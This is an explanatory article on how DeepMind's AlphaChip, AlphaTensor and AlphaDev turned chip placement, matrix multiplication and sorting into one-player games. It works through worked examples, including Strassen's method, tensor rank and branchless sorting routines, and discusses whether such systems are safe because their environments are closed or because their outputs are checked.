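# Game-playing search applied to real design problems, and where its safety comes from

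## What does it mean to turn a design problem into a game?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score, and adjusts itself so that actions that led to high scores become more likely. Researchers have long tested the method on board games because games have exact rules and clear results. Its best-known success came in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the Go professional Lee Sedol four games to one. Plaat (2026) recalls in *Learning to Play* that experts had thought play of that standard was at least ten years away.

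Researchers at Google and DeepMind have since applied related methods to engineering. AlphaChip (2021) arranges the large blocks of a computer chip. AlphaTensor (2022) looks for ways to multiply matrices (rectangular tables of numbers) using fewer multiplications. AlphaDev (2023) builds short routines that sort lists. None of these problems has an opponent, a board or a winner, so each team first had to rewrite its problem as a one-player game.

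### The four parts of the game

A game formulation is a design problem rewritten as states, legal moves, an end condition and a score. The state describes the design so far. The legal moves are the changes the player may make next. The end condition is met when the design is complete or the player has used up the permitted number of moves. The score is a number that a procedure called the evaluator assigns to the finished design. Some evaluators prove that a design is correct, while others test it, measure it or only estimate how good it is.

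For example, suppose an engineer must place three blocks, A, B and C, on a grid two cells high and three cells wide. One wire joins A to C and another joins B to C. Wires run only horizontally and vertically, and the engineer wants to use as little wire as possible. In the game version, the state is the grid with the blocks placed so far. A move puts the next block, in the order A, B, C, on any empty cell. The game ends once C is placed, and the score is minus the total wire length in cells, so less wire gives a higher score.

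There are 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 ways to play this game. The best score is −2, which 20 of the 120 games reach, and the worst is −5. Say that A has gone to the top left corner. The player now has five cells to choose from for B:

| Cell for B | Least total wire still possible | Average total over the four cells left for C |
|---|---|---|
| Top middle | 3 | 3.5 |
| Top right | 2 | 3.5 |
| Bottom left | 3 | 4 |
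| Bottom middle | 2 | 3 |
| Bottom right | 3 | 3 |

Putting B right beside A is a mistake, though it looks tidy. C has to sit next to both of them to reach −2, so B must leave room for it. The player gets no warning at that point because the score comes only after the last move. A good player therefore has to look ahead, or to have learned from earlier games which half-finished layouts are promising.

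A computer can try all 120 games, but real problems have too many possibilities for that. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced AlphaChip, puts the number of ways to place 1,000 clusters of components on a grid of 1,000 cells at more than 10 to the power 2,500. The paper also shows that engineers choose to impose the game on the problem. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues regard chip layout as fundamentally a single large decision, and they split it into a sequence of moves because this made it easier to forbid illegal placements along the way.

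### How an AlphaZero-type system plays

AlphaTensor and AlphaDev are both based on AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero as a search procedure guided by a neural network, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters.

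Given a state *s*, the network returns a probability for each legal move and a prediction of the final result. Researchers often call a network that produces the first a policy network and one that produces the second a value network, although AlphaZero uses one network with both outputs, written (**p**, *v*) = *f*(*s*). In the wiring game, a well-trained policy would put most of its probability for B on the top right and bottom middle cells, and a well-trained value output would predict −2 for either.

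The search procedure is Monte Carlo tree search, which Plaat dates to 2006. It samples lines of play, concentrating on the promising ones, whereas chess programs had traditionally tried every move to a certain depth. The search builds a tree in which each node is a state and each branch a move, with the current state at the root.

The program starts at the root and walks down the tree, picking a branch at each node. It favours moves that have done well so far, that the policy network rates highly, and that it has seldom tried. Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, give the rule for AlphaTensor: choose the move *a* with the largest value of

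Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √(total visits to all moves from s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here Q is the average value found after that move, P is the probability from the policy network, N is the number of times the search has tried the move, and c sets the weight of exploration. Suppose the search is choosing a cell for B after 16 simulations, with c set to 1 and an untrained policy that gives each of the five cells a probability of 0.2. A cell that the search has tried nine times gets a bonus of 0.2 × 4 / 10 = 0.08, while a cell that it has never tried gets 0.2 × 4 / 1 = 0.8. The search therefore tries neglected moves early on and relies more on the measured averages as visits increase.

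When the walk reaches a state that is not yet in the tree, the program adds it and estimates its value. Earlier versions of the method finished the game with more or less random moves and used the result as the estimate. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) gives uniformly random choice as the default when the programmer has no better knowledge to build in. Random play can be a poor guide, as the last column of the table shows. It rates the top middle and top right cells equally, at 3.5, though only the top right cell allows the best layout. An AlphaZero-type system uses the value network's estimate instead. The program then updates the visit count and average of every move on the path back to the root. After a set number of simulations, it makes a real move, usually one that the search visited often, and begins again from the new state.

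Tracking a move's average outcome makes sense against an opponent, who can't be relied on to give the reply the player wants, but a designer has no opponent and needs only one good design. Fawzi and colleagues had AlphaTensor's search use an estimate weighted towards the better outcomes, reasoning that their game contains no chance and that they wanted the best available sequence of moves. With this weighting, the search can favour a move like the one in the top right cell, which has an excellent best case despite its poor average.

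Finished games supply the training data. Each one yields the actual result *z* and, for every state along the way, the proportions **π** in which the search visited the possible moves. Silver and colleagues adjust the parameters θ to reduce the quantity

(z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first term grows as the predicted result gets further from the actual one. The second grows as the policy's probabilities diverge from the search's choices, and the third penalizes extreme parameter values. The network begins with random parameters and plays badly. But search guided by a poor network still chooses somewhat better moves than the network alone. The network learns to imitate those moves, so a stronger network guides the next round of search. The program plays both sides in chess, but it plays a design game alone, and the score of the finished design replaces the win or loss.

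The benefit is that such a system needs to examine far fewer possibilities. AlphaZero searched about 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, the leading conventional program of the time, searched 70 million. AlphaZero lost none of the 100 games that Silver and colleagues ran between the two programs.

### Given rules and learned rules

AlphaZero looks ahead using the true rules of the game, so it can compute exactly what follows any move from any state. Its successor, MuZero, plans without those rules. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) trained a network to predict what matters for planning (the reward, the best move and the eventual result) and ran the search on those predictions. MuZero matched AlphaZero's strength in all three board games. On Atari video games, extra search during play helped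 much less than it did in Go and brought almost no improvement beyond about 100 simulations. They suggest this may be because the learned model was less accurate on Atari.

Design games rarely need this. The engineers wrote the rules themselves, so a program can compute the result of each move without error. In AlphaTensor, a move subtracts one array of numbers from another, and in AlphaDev, it adds one instruction to a piece of code. The search's estimate of how good a half-finished design is may still be wrong.

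### AlphaChip plays without tree search

AlphaChip shares the game formulation with the other two systems but uses a different method. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* likens it to AlphaGo and AlphaZero and says that it treats chip layout as "a kind of game". As Mirhoseini and colleagues published it, however, AlphaChip is a learned policy with no tree search.

The team trained the policy network with proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning technique. The network places the large blocks, called macros, one at a time and receives a score at the end. Training makes moves more likely if they led to a better result than the value network had predicted, and less likely if they led to a worse one. A limit on each update keeps the policy from changing too much at once. On a new chip, the trained network runs once per macro and proposes a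 location without simulating alternatives. A full placement takes less than a second, but the team usually trained the network further on the new chip, for up to six hours, to get better results.

A policy can be strong on its own. When Schrittwieser and colleagues cut MuZero's search on Atari games to a single simulation, so that the policy network alone chose the moves, it still played well. But that policy had learned by imitating a search, and AlphaChip's had not. An explanation of safety that depends on tree search could therefore apply to AlphaTensor and AlphaDev at most.

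### Which problems suit the treatment

To become a game, a design problem needs legal moves that a program can generate, though there can be very many of them. Chess and Go have at most a few hundred legal moves at a time, whereas AlphaTensor's game has more than a trillion in most cases of interest. Fawzi and colleagues handled this by having the network propose a sample of the moves.

It also needs a fast way to score designs, because these systems learn from enormous numbers of finished games. Chip designers may wait up to 72 hours for commercial software to assess one layout. Mirhoseini and colleagues say their method needs tens of thousands of examples. At 72 hours each, 10,000 assessments run one after another would take about 82 years. They therefore wanted a score that a computer could calculate in a few milliseconds, and built it from rough estimates of wire length and crowding.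 This is a proxy score, a quick estimate that the system optimises in place of the quality people want.

The remaining requirement is a score that people can trust, which conflicts with the need for a score that takes little computation. The three systems meet this requirement to very different degrees. A completed AlphaTensor game is itself a proof that the multiplication method is correct. AlphaDev's evaluator runs each candidate routine on test inputs and compares the results with the right answers. AlphaChip's proxy only has to roughly track the real quality of a chip, so a layout can score well and still perform poorly. Trust in the score needs the closest attention because a system that optimises hard against a score will find whatever it rewards, including designs it rewards by mistake.

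### From the game to the world

Any discussion of safety needs to distinguish three stages. The first is training inside the game. An environment is closed if a program computes the states, moves and score without taking input from anything outside or acting on it. Self-play chess fits this definition perfectly. AlphaDev fits it a little less well when its score is a running time, because candidate code must then run on physical processors to be measured.

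The game's output is a finished design, such as a formula, a piece of code or a chip layout. People normally use the design without the network that produced it. Programmers who use AlphaDev's sorting routines, for example, run a few dozen fixed instructions, which anyone can read and test, without running the system that found them.

The last stage is the destination, which covers who uses the output, where, on what scale, and how easily they can withdraw it. Destinations vary far more than the games do. AlphaDev's routines went into a standard C++ library, whose maintainers can replace a faulty routine in the next release. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* that computers call the routines trillions of times a day. AlphaChip's layouts went into Google's own processors, and a layout can't be changed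 once the chip is made.

There are two competing explanations for what makes such systems safe. One is that the environment is closed, so a system that has only ever acted inside a game has no means of doing harm outside it. The other is that the system's outputs go to places where people catch mistakes or where mistakes do little damage.

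## How did AlphaTensor find new ways to multiply matrices?

Neural networks, computer graphics and weather simulations all rely on multiplying matrices. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do this with fewer multiplications than the method taught in schools, which people had long assumed was the best possible. Mathematicians have looked for more such methods ever since. DeepMind's team turned that search into a game by using a known algebraic fact, that each method corresponds to a way of breaking one fixed array of numbers into simple pieces.

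### Strassen's seven multiplications

Let A and B be 2 by 2 matrices and C their product. Each entry of C combines a row of A with a column of B, so c₁₁ = a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁, c₁₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, and so on. This takes eight multiplications and four additions. Strassen's method uses seven multiplications, which Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) write out in full in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*. The right-hand column below gives their values when A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8).

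| Product | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| m₁ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) | 1 × (−2) = −2 |
| m₂ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂ | 3 × 8 = 24 |
| m₃ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁ | 7 × 5 = 35 |
| m₄ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂) | −2 × 15 = −30 |
| m₅ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂) | 5 × 13 = 65 |
| m₆ = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁) | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| m₇ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂) | 2 × 11 = 22 |

Adding and subtracting these products gives the four entries of C:

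- c₁₁ = m₅ + m₄ − m₂ + m₆ = 65 − 30 − 24 + 8 = 19
- c₁₂ = m₂ + m₁ = 24 − 2 = 22
- c₂₁ = m₆ + m₃ = 8 + 35 = 43
- c₂₂ = m₅ + m₇ + m₁ − m₃ = 65 + 22 − 2 − 35 = 50

Strassen's method needs 18 additions and subtractions where the school method needs four, so it isn't worth using when the entries are single numbers. It is useful when the entries are themselves large matrices, because multiplying large matrices takes far more work than adding them. Two 4 by 4 matrices, for example, can each be split into four 2 by 2 blocks, which are then treated as entries. Although order matters when multiplying matrices, Strassen's formulas still work for blocks because they always keep the part from A on the left and the part from B on the right. They require seven block products of seven multiplications each, for a total of 49 instead of 64.

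Each further doubling of the matrix size multiplies the number of multiplications by seven. Multiplying matrices of size N = 2ᵏ therefore takes 7ᵏ = N^(log₂ 7) ≈ N^2.807 multiplications, compared with N³ for the school method. In general, a method that multiplies n by n matrices with R multiplications has the exponent log_n R when applied recursively. The additions change the total number of operations but not the exponent.

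Small savings therefore compound. Multiplying two 1,024 by 1,024 matrices takes about 1,074 million multiplications with the school method and 282 million with Strassen's. A 4 by 4 method with 47 multiplications, two fewer than Strassen's 49, would take 229 million. Its exponent is log₄ 47, just under 2.778.

Theorists have proved that far lower exponents are possible, and the best known in 2022 was about 2.373. But Fawzi and colleagues point out that the methods behind those proofs become worthwhile only for astronomically large matrices. They instead looked for explicit methods for small matrices, which people can use directly or apply repeatedly to blocks of larger ones.

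### A method as a sum of simple terms

A tensor here is a three-dimensional array of numbers. The tensor for 2 by 2 multiplication is a cube of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 cells. One axis lists the four entries of A, another those of B, and the third those of C. A cell contains 1 if the product of its A entry and its B entry is a term in the sum for its C entry, and 0 otherwise. Because c₁₁ = a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁, the cells (a₁₁, b₁₁, c₁₁) and (a₁₂, b₂₁, c₁₁) each contain 1. The cube has eight 1s in all and is the same whatever numbers the matrices hold.

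A rank-one term is an array built from three lists of numbers, u, v and w. Each cell holds the product of one number from each list, and mathematicians write the array as u ⊗ v ⊗ w. Every multiplication in a method like Strassen's corresponds to one such term: u gives the combination of A's entries on the left of the product, v gives the combination of B's entries on the right, and w determines which entries of C the result is added to or subtracted from.

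Strassen adds the product m₁ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) to both c₁₂ and c₂₂. With the entries in the order 11, 12, 21, 22, its lists are u = (1, 0, 0, 0), v = (0, 1, 0, −1) and w = (0, 1, 0, 1). The resulting term has four non-zero cells. Only one of them, a₁₁b₁₂ in c₁₂, belongs in the answer, so other products have to cancel the rest. m₂ removes a₁₁b₂₂ from c₁₂, m₅ removes it from c₂₂, and m₇ removes a₁₁b₁₂ from c₂₂. The method works because the seven terms add up to exactly the original cube.

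The rank of a tensor is the smallest number of rank-one terms that add up to it. For a matrix multiplication tensor, this is the smallest number of multiplications that any method of this form needs. The rank of a matrix is quick to compute, but finding the rank of a three-dimensional tensor is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient general method. The answer is unknown even for multiplying 3 by 3 matrices. Laderman found a method with 23 multiplications in 1976, but nobody knows whether 23 is the minimum.

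### The rules of TensorGame

Fawzi and colleagues call their game TensorGame. It starts with the tensor for the chosen matrix sizes. In each move, the player chooses three lists of numbers, u, v and w, and the program subtracts u ⊗ v ⊗ w from the current tensor. The goal is to reach a tensor of zeros in as few moves as possible.

Every move earns a reward of −1, so Strassen's method scores −7 and the school method −8. Fawzi and colleagues also limited each game to 125 moves. A player who runs out of moves receives a further penalty equal to an upper bound on the number of terms needed to clear what remains, so leaving a game unfinished is never worthwhile.

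As in the wiring example, the tidy move is a mistake. Playing m₁ first clears one of the eight 1s but fills three empty cells, so the number of non-zero cells rises from eight to ten. A player who just removed a 1 with each move would finish in eight moves and never find Strassen's method.

The player may use only the coefficients −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 in ordinary arithmetic, and only 0 and 1 in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. Whole numbers keep the subtraction exact, but the restriction can rule out good methods that need other coefficients. Even with this restriction, the 4 by 4 game in ordinary arithmetic has 5⁴⁸, or about 3.6 × 10³³, possible moves, because each move consists of 48 numbers with five choices for each. The network samples 32 of these moves at each new state.

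Reaching zero proves that the method is correct. If subtracting R terms from the starting tensor leaves zero, those terms must add up to the starting tensor. That tensor defines multiplication for every pair of matrices of the right size, so the method gives the right answer for every pair too. No one has to try it on test matrices or trust the neural network. To check a 4 by 4 method, a short program adds up the terms and compares the sum with the starting tensor in all 4,096 cells.

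### Training the player

AlphaZero learned chess from self-play alone, but that was not enough for TensorGame, because an untrained network almost never clears a large tensor in a reasonable number of moves. Breaking a tensor into terms is hard, but Fawzi and colleagues could easily add random terms together to make a tensor with one known solution. They made five million of these synthetic demonstrations and trained the network to imitate the solutions. Demonstrations made up 90 per cent of the training data at first and 25 per cent later, when most of the rest came from AlphaTensor's own games. Although random tensors don't look much like matrix multiplication tensors, training on both kinds worked much better than training on either alone.

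Fawzi and colleagues also generated 100,000 random changes of basis and ran games in all of them. A change of basis rewrites a tensor in different coordinates, like redrawing the grid lines on a map at a different angle. The new tensor has the same rank, and a simple calculation turns any solution back into one for the original, so AlphaTensor needed a good solution in only one basis.

To see how much these aids mattered, Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) repeated the search for 4 by 4 methods in ordinary arithmetic, removing one component each time. The full system found methods with 49 multiplications. The best method needed 58 without changes of basis and 60 without self-play. Without synthetic demonstrations it needed 64, the same as the school method. The system did begin with no knowledge of existing algorithms, as they say in *Discovering novel algorithms with AlphaTensor*, but the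 result still depended heavily on what they knew about the mathematics of tensors.

It also helped to train a single network on all matrix sizes up to 5 by 5. A network trained only on 4 by 4 matrices modulo 2 got no lower than 49 multiplications, whereas the one trained on every size reached 47. Its solutions for smaller rectangular matrices seem to have helped it solve larger ones. Training took about a week on 64 cores of Google's machine-learning chips (TPUs), while 1,600 copies of the player, called actors, generated games on other TPUs.

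### What AlphaTensor found

AlphaTensor's best-known result is a method for multiplying 4 by 4 matrices modulo 2 with 47 multiplications. Strassen's method uses 49, and no one had improved on that number in this setting for about 50 years.

In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor's best result for 4 by 4 matrices was still 49 multiplications, but it improved on several other sizes. Multiplying a 4 by 5 matrix by a 5 by 5 matrix takes 100 multiplications with the school method. People had reduced this to 80, and AlphaTensor reduced it to 76. The gain applies to that size. If a method multiplies an n by m matrix by an m by p matrix in R multiplications, its exponent is three times the logarithm of R to the base n × m × p, which is about 2.821 here. Strassen's method has a lower exponent, 2.807, so it would still need fewer multiplications for very large matrices.

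The team also beat the records for more than 70 matrix sizes, up to 12 by 12, by combining small methods into larger ones. For example, they built a method for 9 by 9 matrices with 498 multiplications from 15 smaller products.

AlphaTensor also found many methods for the same task. Before 2022, the only known way to multiply 4 by 4 matrices with 49 multiplications was to apply Strassen's method twice. Fawzi and colleagues proved that AlphaTensor had found at least 14,235 others, none of which is a rewritten version of another. They differ in how many additions they need and how rounding affects them, so engineers can choose among them.

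The team used AlphaTensor to find ways to multiply a vector by a skew-symmetric matrix, in which each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal. They noticed a pattern in its solutions for small sizes and proved that it holds for every size n. The resulting method uses (n − 1)(n + 2)/2 multiplications. For large n, that is about half as many as earlier methods needed.

### Running time as part of the score

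Fewer multiplications don't guarantee a faster program, since a computer also spends time on additions and moving data. In a separate experiment, Fawzi and colleagues added measured speed to the reward. They split each 8,192 by 8,192 matrix into a 4 by 4 grid of blocks and had AlphaTensor look for the fastest way to multiply the matrices using those blocks on each of two processors, Nvidia's V100 GPU and Google's TPU v2.

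Whenever a game reached zero, AlphaTensor sent the method to a server that compiled it and timed it. The extra reward was

5 × (time for Strassen's method applied twice / time for the new method − 0.8)

A method as fast as Strassen's earns 1 extra point, and one that is 10 per cent faster earns 1.5, so a 10 per cent speed gain counts as much as saving half a multiplication. Only completed games qualify for this reward, so a fast but incorrect method cannot earn it.

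Speed was hard to measure. In repeated timings of one method on the GPU, its advantage ranged from 4 to 11.6 per cent, mainly because the processor's clock speed kept changing. The team reduced the noise by timing Strassen's method alongside each candidate and by testing the most promising candidates on up to 17 servers. This version of the game is no longer strictly a closed environment, because part of its score comes from physical machines.

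DeepMind announced that the resulting methods were 10 to 20 per cent faster than the commonly used ones on the same hardware. Much of that gain was already available from Strassen's method. On the TPU, at the size used in training, Strassen's method was 6.6 per cent faster than standard multiplication and AlphaTensor's was 10.3 per cent faster. The timings also left out the time spent splitting the matrices and reassembling the result, which Fawzi and colleagues argued a careful programmer could almost eliminate. The fastest methods used more additions than Strassen's, but in patterns that the compiler could merge with other operations. A method tuned for one processor did less well on the other.

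### What the score left out

A method that scores −47 in the modulo 2 game can't be used to simulate the weather, which requires ordinary arithmetic. In arithmetic modulo 2, 1 and −1 are the same number, so terms can cancel that would not cancel in ordinary arithmetic. Fawzi and colleagues tried to convert their 47-multiplication methods by replacing each 1 with either 1 or −1. They used a solver, a program that can settle such questions conclusively, to prove that no choice of signs would work. The proof covers only the methods they had found, so another 47-multiplication method might still exist for ordinary numbers.

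The game's score also didn't account for rounding errors. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so small errors can build up even in a method that is exact in theory. Strassen's method is already less accurate than the school method. After the search, Fawzi and colleagues measured this with a stability factor, where lower is better. Strassen's method applied twice has a factor of 144, while the methods AlphaTensor found for 4 by 4 matrices ranged from 136, which is slightly better, to 1,046, which is about seven times worse. All of them were provably correct and had the same score in the game, so someone who picked one at random could get a method unsuitable for precise work.

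AlphaTensor's choice of coefficients ruled out some methods. In 2025 AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models write and revise programs, found a way to multiply 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers (numbers that involve the square root of −1) with 48 multiplications. Winograd had published a method that uses 48 multiplications long before, but it works only when the order of multiplication doesn't matter, so it can't be applied to blocks. Dumas and colleagues mention another similar result that predates AlphaEvolve's.

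They then showed that complex numbers were unnecessary by applying a change of basis to AlphaEvolve's method, which gave an equivalent method that uses only rational numbers (whole numbers and fractions). The new method works in any arithmetic that allows division by 2, which includes the real numbers but excludes arithmetic modulo 2. Its exponent is about 2.7925. AlphaTensor could not have found the method in this form because its permitted coefficients included no fractions.

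In 2026 the same three mathematicians, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, searched equivalent versions of the 48-multiplication method for one that limits rounding errors (*A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices*). On one measure, its guaranteed error bound grows with matrix size as n to the power 2.335, compared with 2.628 for their earlier version and 2.772 for Strassen's method. Strassen's method still has the better guarantee on the measure that most researchers use, but the new version was more accurate than earlier fast methods in tests on random matrices. It uses about 20 per cent more arithmetic operations than a leaner, less accurate version of the same method.

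### Flip graphs and the present records

Most of the progress since 2022 has come from a technique that involves no neural network. Kauers (2025), in *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication*, credits the idea to a 2023 paper that he wrote with Jakob Moosbauer. A flip graph is a network whose points are all the correct methods for a given matrix size. A link joins two methods if a small change turns one into the other. The basic change, a flip, applies to two terms that share a factor:

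a ⊗ b ⊗ c + a ⊗ b′ ⊗ c′ = a ⊗ (b + b′) ⊗ c + a ⊗ b′ ⊗ (c′ − c)

Both sides are equal, so the new method is as correct as the old one. Sometimes a flip leaves two terms with two factors in common, and these terms can merge into one, which saves a multiplication. A computer searches for such savings by starting from the school method and making random flips. Every step through a flip graph gives a correct method, whereas a TensorGame player has one only after the last move.

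Later researchers improved the walk. Arai, Ichikawa and Hukushima added a "plus" move, which temporarily lengthens a method so the search can escape a dead end. Moosbauer and Poole restricted the search to symmetric methods, which leaves fewer to search. According to *Exploring Commutative Matrix Multiplication Schemes via Flip Graphs* (2025), researchers usually search modulo 2 because it is simple and fast. They then try to extend the results to the whole numbers, but often can't.

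Medley, Gokul and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over $\mathbb{F}_2$*, ran this kind of search on a single Nvidia H200 GPU. Starting from the school method, their program reached 47 multiplications for 4 by 4 matrices in all ten runs, after about 40 seconds on average. The comparison with AlphaTensor's week on a large cluster is uneven, because Medley and colleagues knew that 47 was possible, had newer hardware and tuned their program to each size, while AlphaTensor was learning to handle many sizes at once. Still, their result shows that finding a 47-multiplication method does not require a learning system.

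They also reduced the record for 7 by 7 matrices modulo 2 from 248 multiplications to 245. The search ran unattended, and the team kept no record of its exact settings or how long it took. They published the method with a program that verifies it, so anyone can check it without knowing how the search went.

The widest recent survey for ordinary arithmetic is Perminov's *Meta Flip Graph meets Serendipitous Product* (2026), which covers all 680 matrix formats with dimensions from 2 to 16. Perminov improved the record for 207 of them, using a laptop and a desktop computer. About a tenth of the gains came from flip graph searches alone. Most came from a way of combining two methods into a larger one that needs fewer multiplications than the usual combination. In one example, combining a 20-multiplication method with a 14-multiplication method would usually take 20 × 14 = 280 multiplications.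 But four pairs of terms in the larger method share a factor, and each pair can use a single 26-multiplication method instead of two 14-multiplication methods, which reduces the total to 272. Perminov counts 52 formats whose methods now have a lower exponent than Strassen's.

The table compares AlphaTensor's results with the current records for three sizes, with 4 by 4 matrices listed once for each kind of arithmetic.

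| Matrices | Arithmetic | School method | AlphaTensor (2022) | Record in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 by 4 | Modulo 2 | 64 | 47 | 47 |
| 4 by 4 | Real or complex | 64 | 49 | 48 (AlphaEvolve; Dumas and colleagues) |
| 5 by 5 | Modulo 2 | 125 | 96 | 93 (Moosbauer and Poole) |
| 9 by 9 | Ordinary | 729 | 498 | 486 (Perminov) |

### From records to use

Fawzi and colleagues put the multiplication methods AlphaTensor found online for anyone to download. They don't report that any production system uses these methods, and neither do Medley and colleagues, Perminov, or Dumas and colleagues. In its announcement, DeepMind says only that the methods could make computing more efficient.

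Engineers have shown more interest in fast matrix multiplication in general. *FalconGEMM* (2026) describes software that chooses a suitable method for each matrix shape and processor, then generates the code to run it. In tests on the calculations used by large language models, it was about 8 to 18 per cent faster than standard libraries and 12 to 56 per cent faster than competing fast methods, including AlphaTensor's. Its developers want to make such methods practical for production systems.

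## How did AlphaDev find shorter sorting routines?

Engineers could use AlphaDev's results sooner than AlphaTensor's because so much software uses sorting. A standard library usually sorts a long list by splitting it repeatedly, then sorting the short pieces with a routine for three, four or five numbers. That routine may run thousands of times in one long sort, so even a tiny saving can add up. DeepMind's team looked for savings in the individual instructions that the processor carries out, one level below the programming language.

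### Sorting without branches

A processor works on values in registers, a small set of storage slots that it can reach faster than main memory. Programmers write in a language such as C++, and a compiler translates their code into assembly instructions, each a small step for the processor. Sorting needs only a few kinds of instruction. A move copies a value from one place to another. A compare sets a flag that records which of two values is larger. A conditional move copies a value only if the flag has a certain setting. A jump sends the processor to another part of the program, and can also depend on the flag.

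Jumps that depend on data are slow because modern processors start later instructions before earlier ones have finished. At such a jump, the processor must predict which way the program will go, and it discards work if the prediction is wrong. Branchless code avoids these jumps by running the same instructions in the same order for every input, and only its conditional moves behave differently. *Applying Sorting Networks to Synthesize Optimized Sorting Libraries* (Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues, 2015) found that this kind of code was much faster on real processors, even though counting comparisons and swaps predicted no real advantage. The speedup came from conditional moves and the processor's ability to execute several instructions at once.

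Programmers usually base such code on a sorting network, which is a fixed list of comparators. Each comparator looks at two positions and swaps their values if they are in the wrong order. Three comparators are enough to sort three numbers. The first compares the second and third positions, the next compares the first and third, and the last compares the first and second. The list 3, 5, 2 becomes 3, 2, 5 after the first comparator, stays the same after the next, and becomes 2, 3, 5 after the last.

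The programmer Justine (2023) describes the usual code for a comparator, which takes four instructions: copy one value to a spare register, compare the two values, and make two conditional moves. The copy preserves a value that the first conditional move may overwrite and the second one needs. Sorting three numbers takes three comparators, or 12 instructions, plus six more to load the numbers from memory and store them again. That makes a total of 18 instructions for AlphaDev to beat. The same calculation gives 28 for four numbers, which need five comparators, and 46 for five numbers, which need nine.

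### AssemblyGame

Mankowitz and colleagues call their game AssemblyGame. The player starts with an empty program, and each move appends one instruction. The state is the program so far, plus the contents of the registers and memory after it runs on a set of test inputs. AlphaDev processes the instructions with a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, and the registers and memory with a separate network.

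The reward has one part for sorting the test inputs correctly and another for speed. The team measured speed either by counting instructions or by timing the program on real processors.

Timing is noisy because other activity on a machine can slow a program down. Such noise rarely makes a program faster, so the team used the fifth percentile of the measurements, which is faster than about 95% of them. They used ten machines during training and 100 for the final comparison. AlphaDev's value network has separate outputs that predict a program's correctness and its running time. The search relied on these predictions, so the team timed fewer than one in 50,000 of the programs that AlphaDev generated.

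A single wrong instruction can break an otherwise correct program, which makes the game hard to learn. The team limited the moves with a few rules. For example, the player may not read an empty register or make two comparisons in a row, since the second would overwrite the result of the first. AlphaDev had no example solutions to imitate, unlike AlphaTensor, which trained on millions of them. Training took two days at most, with up to 512 copies of the player generating games.

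### How the swap move saves an instruction

AlphaDev's routine for sorting three numbers has 17 instructions. The table shows how one version, from Mankowitz and colleagues' supplement, sorts 3, 5, 2. P, Q, R and S stand for its four registers.

| Instructions | What they do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Load the second number into S and the third into both P and Q | S = 5, P = 2, Q = 2 |
| 4–6 | Compare Q with S, then leave the smaller number in P and the larger in Q | P = 2, Q = 5 |
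| 7–8 | Copy Q to S and load the first number into R | S = 5, R = 3 |
| 9–11 | Compare S with R, then leave the smaller number in S and the larger in Q | S = 3, Q = 5 |
| 12 | Store Q in third place | 5 is in place |
| 13–15 | Compare R with P; if R is larger, copy P to R, and otherwise copy P to S | R = 2, S = 3 |
| 16–17 | Store S in second place and R in first | 2, 3, 5 |

The saving is in instructions 13 to 15, where a comparator takes three instructions instead of four. The first comparator leaves the first number, A, alone and sorts the other two into B and C, so that B ≤ C. The next one compares A with C and finds min(A, C) and max(A, C). The larger value, max(A, C), is the largest of the three numbers. In the ordinary network, the last comparator then compares min(A, C) with B, so the first output is min(A, B, C) and the middle one is max(min(A, C), B).

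Because B ≤ C, the first output is always min(A, B), and the routine can find it by comparing B with A, which is still in register R. If A ≤ B, the first output is A and the middle one is B. If A > B, the first output is B and the middle one is min(A, C), which is already in S. In either case, the routine only has to copy B over a value it no longer needs. It never overwrites B, so it needs no spare copy. Mankowitz and colleagues call this the AlphaDev swap move.

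AlphaDev found a similar saving, called the copy move, in a routine that sorts eight numbers. Part of the usual network computes max(B, min(A, C, D)) as one of its outputs. Earlier comparators guarantee that D ≥ min(A, C), so D can't affect the minimum, and max(B, min(A, C)) gives the same answer with one instruction fewer. Both moves rely on a fact about the values at that point in the program that a programmer translating each comparator separately would overlook.

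### Results for other routines

The table gives the number of instructions in AlphaDev's routines when the reward was based on program length. The last column comes from separate runs in which the reward was based on measured time. A variable sort handles any list up to the stated length.

| Routine | AlphaDev | Human benchmark | Reduction in running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort 3 | 17 | 18 | – |
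| Sort 4 | 28 | 28 | – |
| Sort 5 | 42 | 46 | – |
| Variable sort, up to 3 | 21 | 33 | 3.9% |
| Variable sort, up to 4 | 37 | 66 | 5.3% |
| Variable sort, up to 5 | 63 | 115 | 5.8% |
| VarInt | 27 | 31 | 67% |

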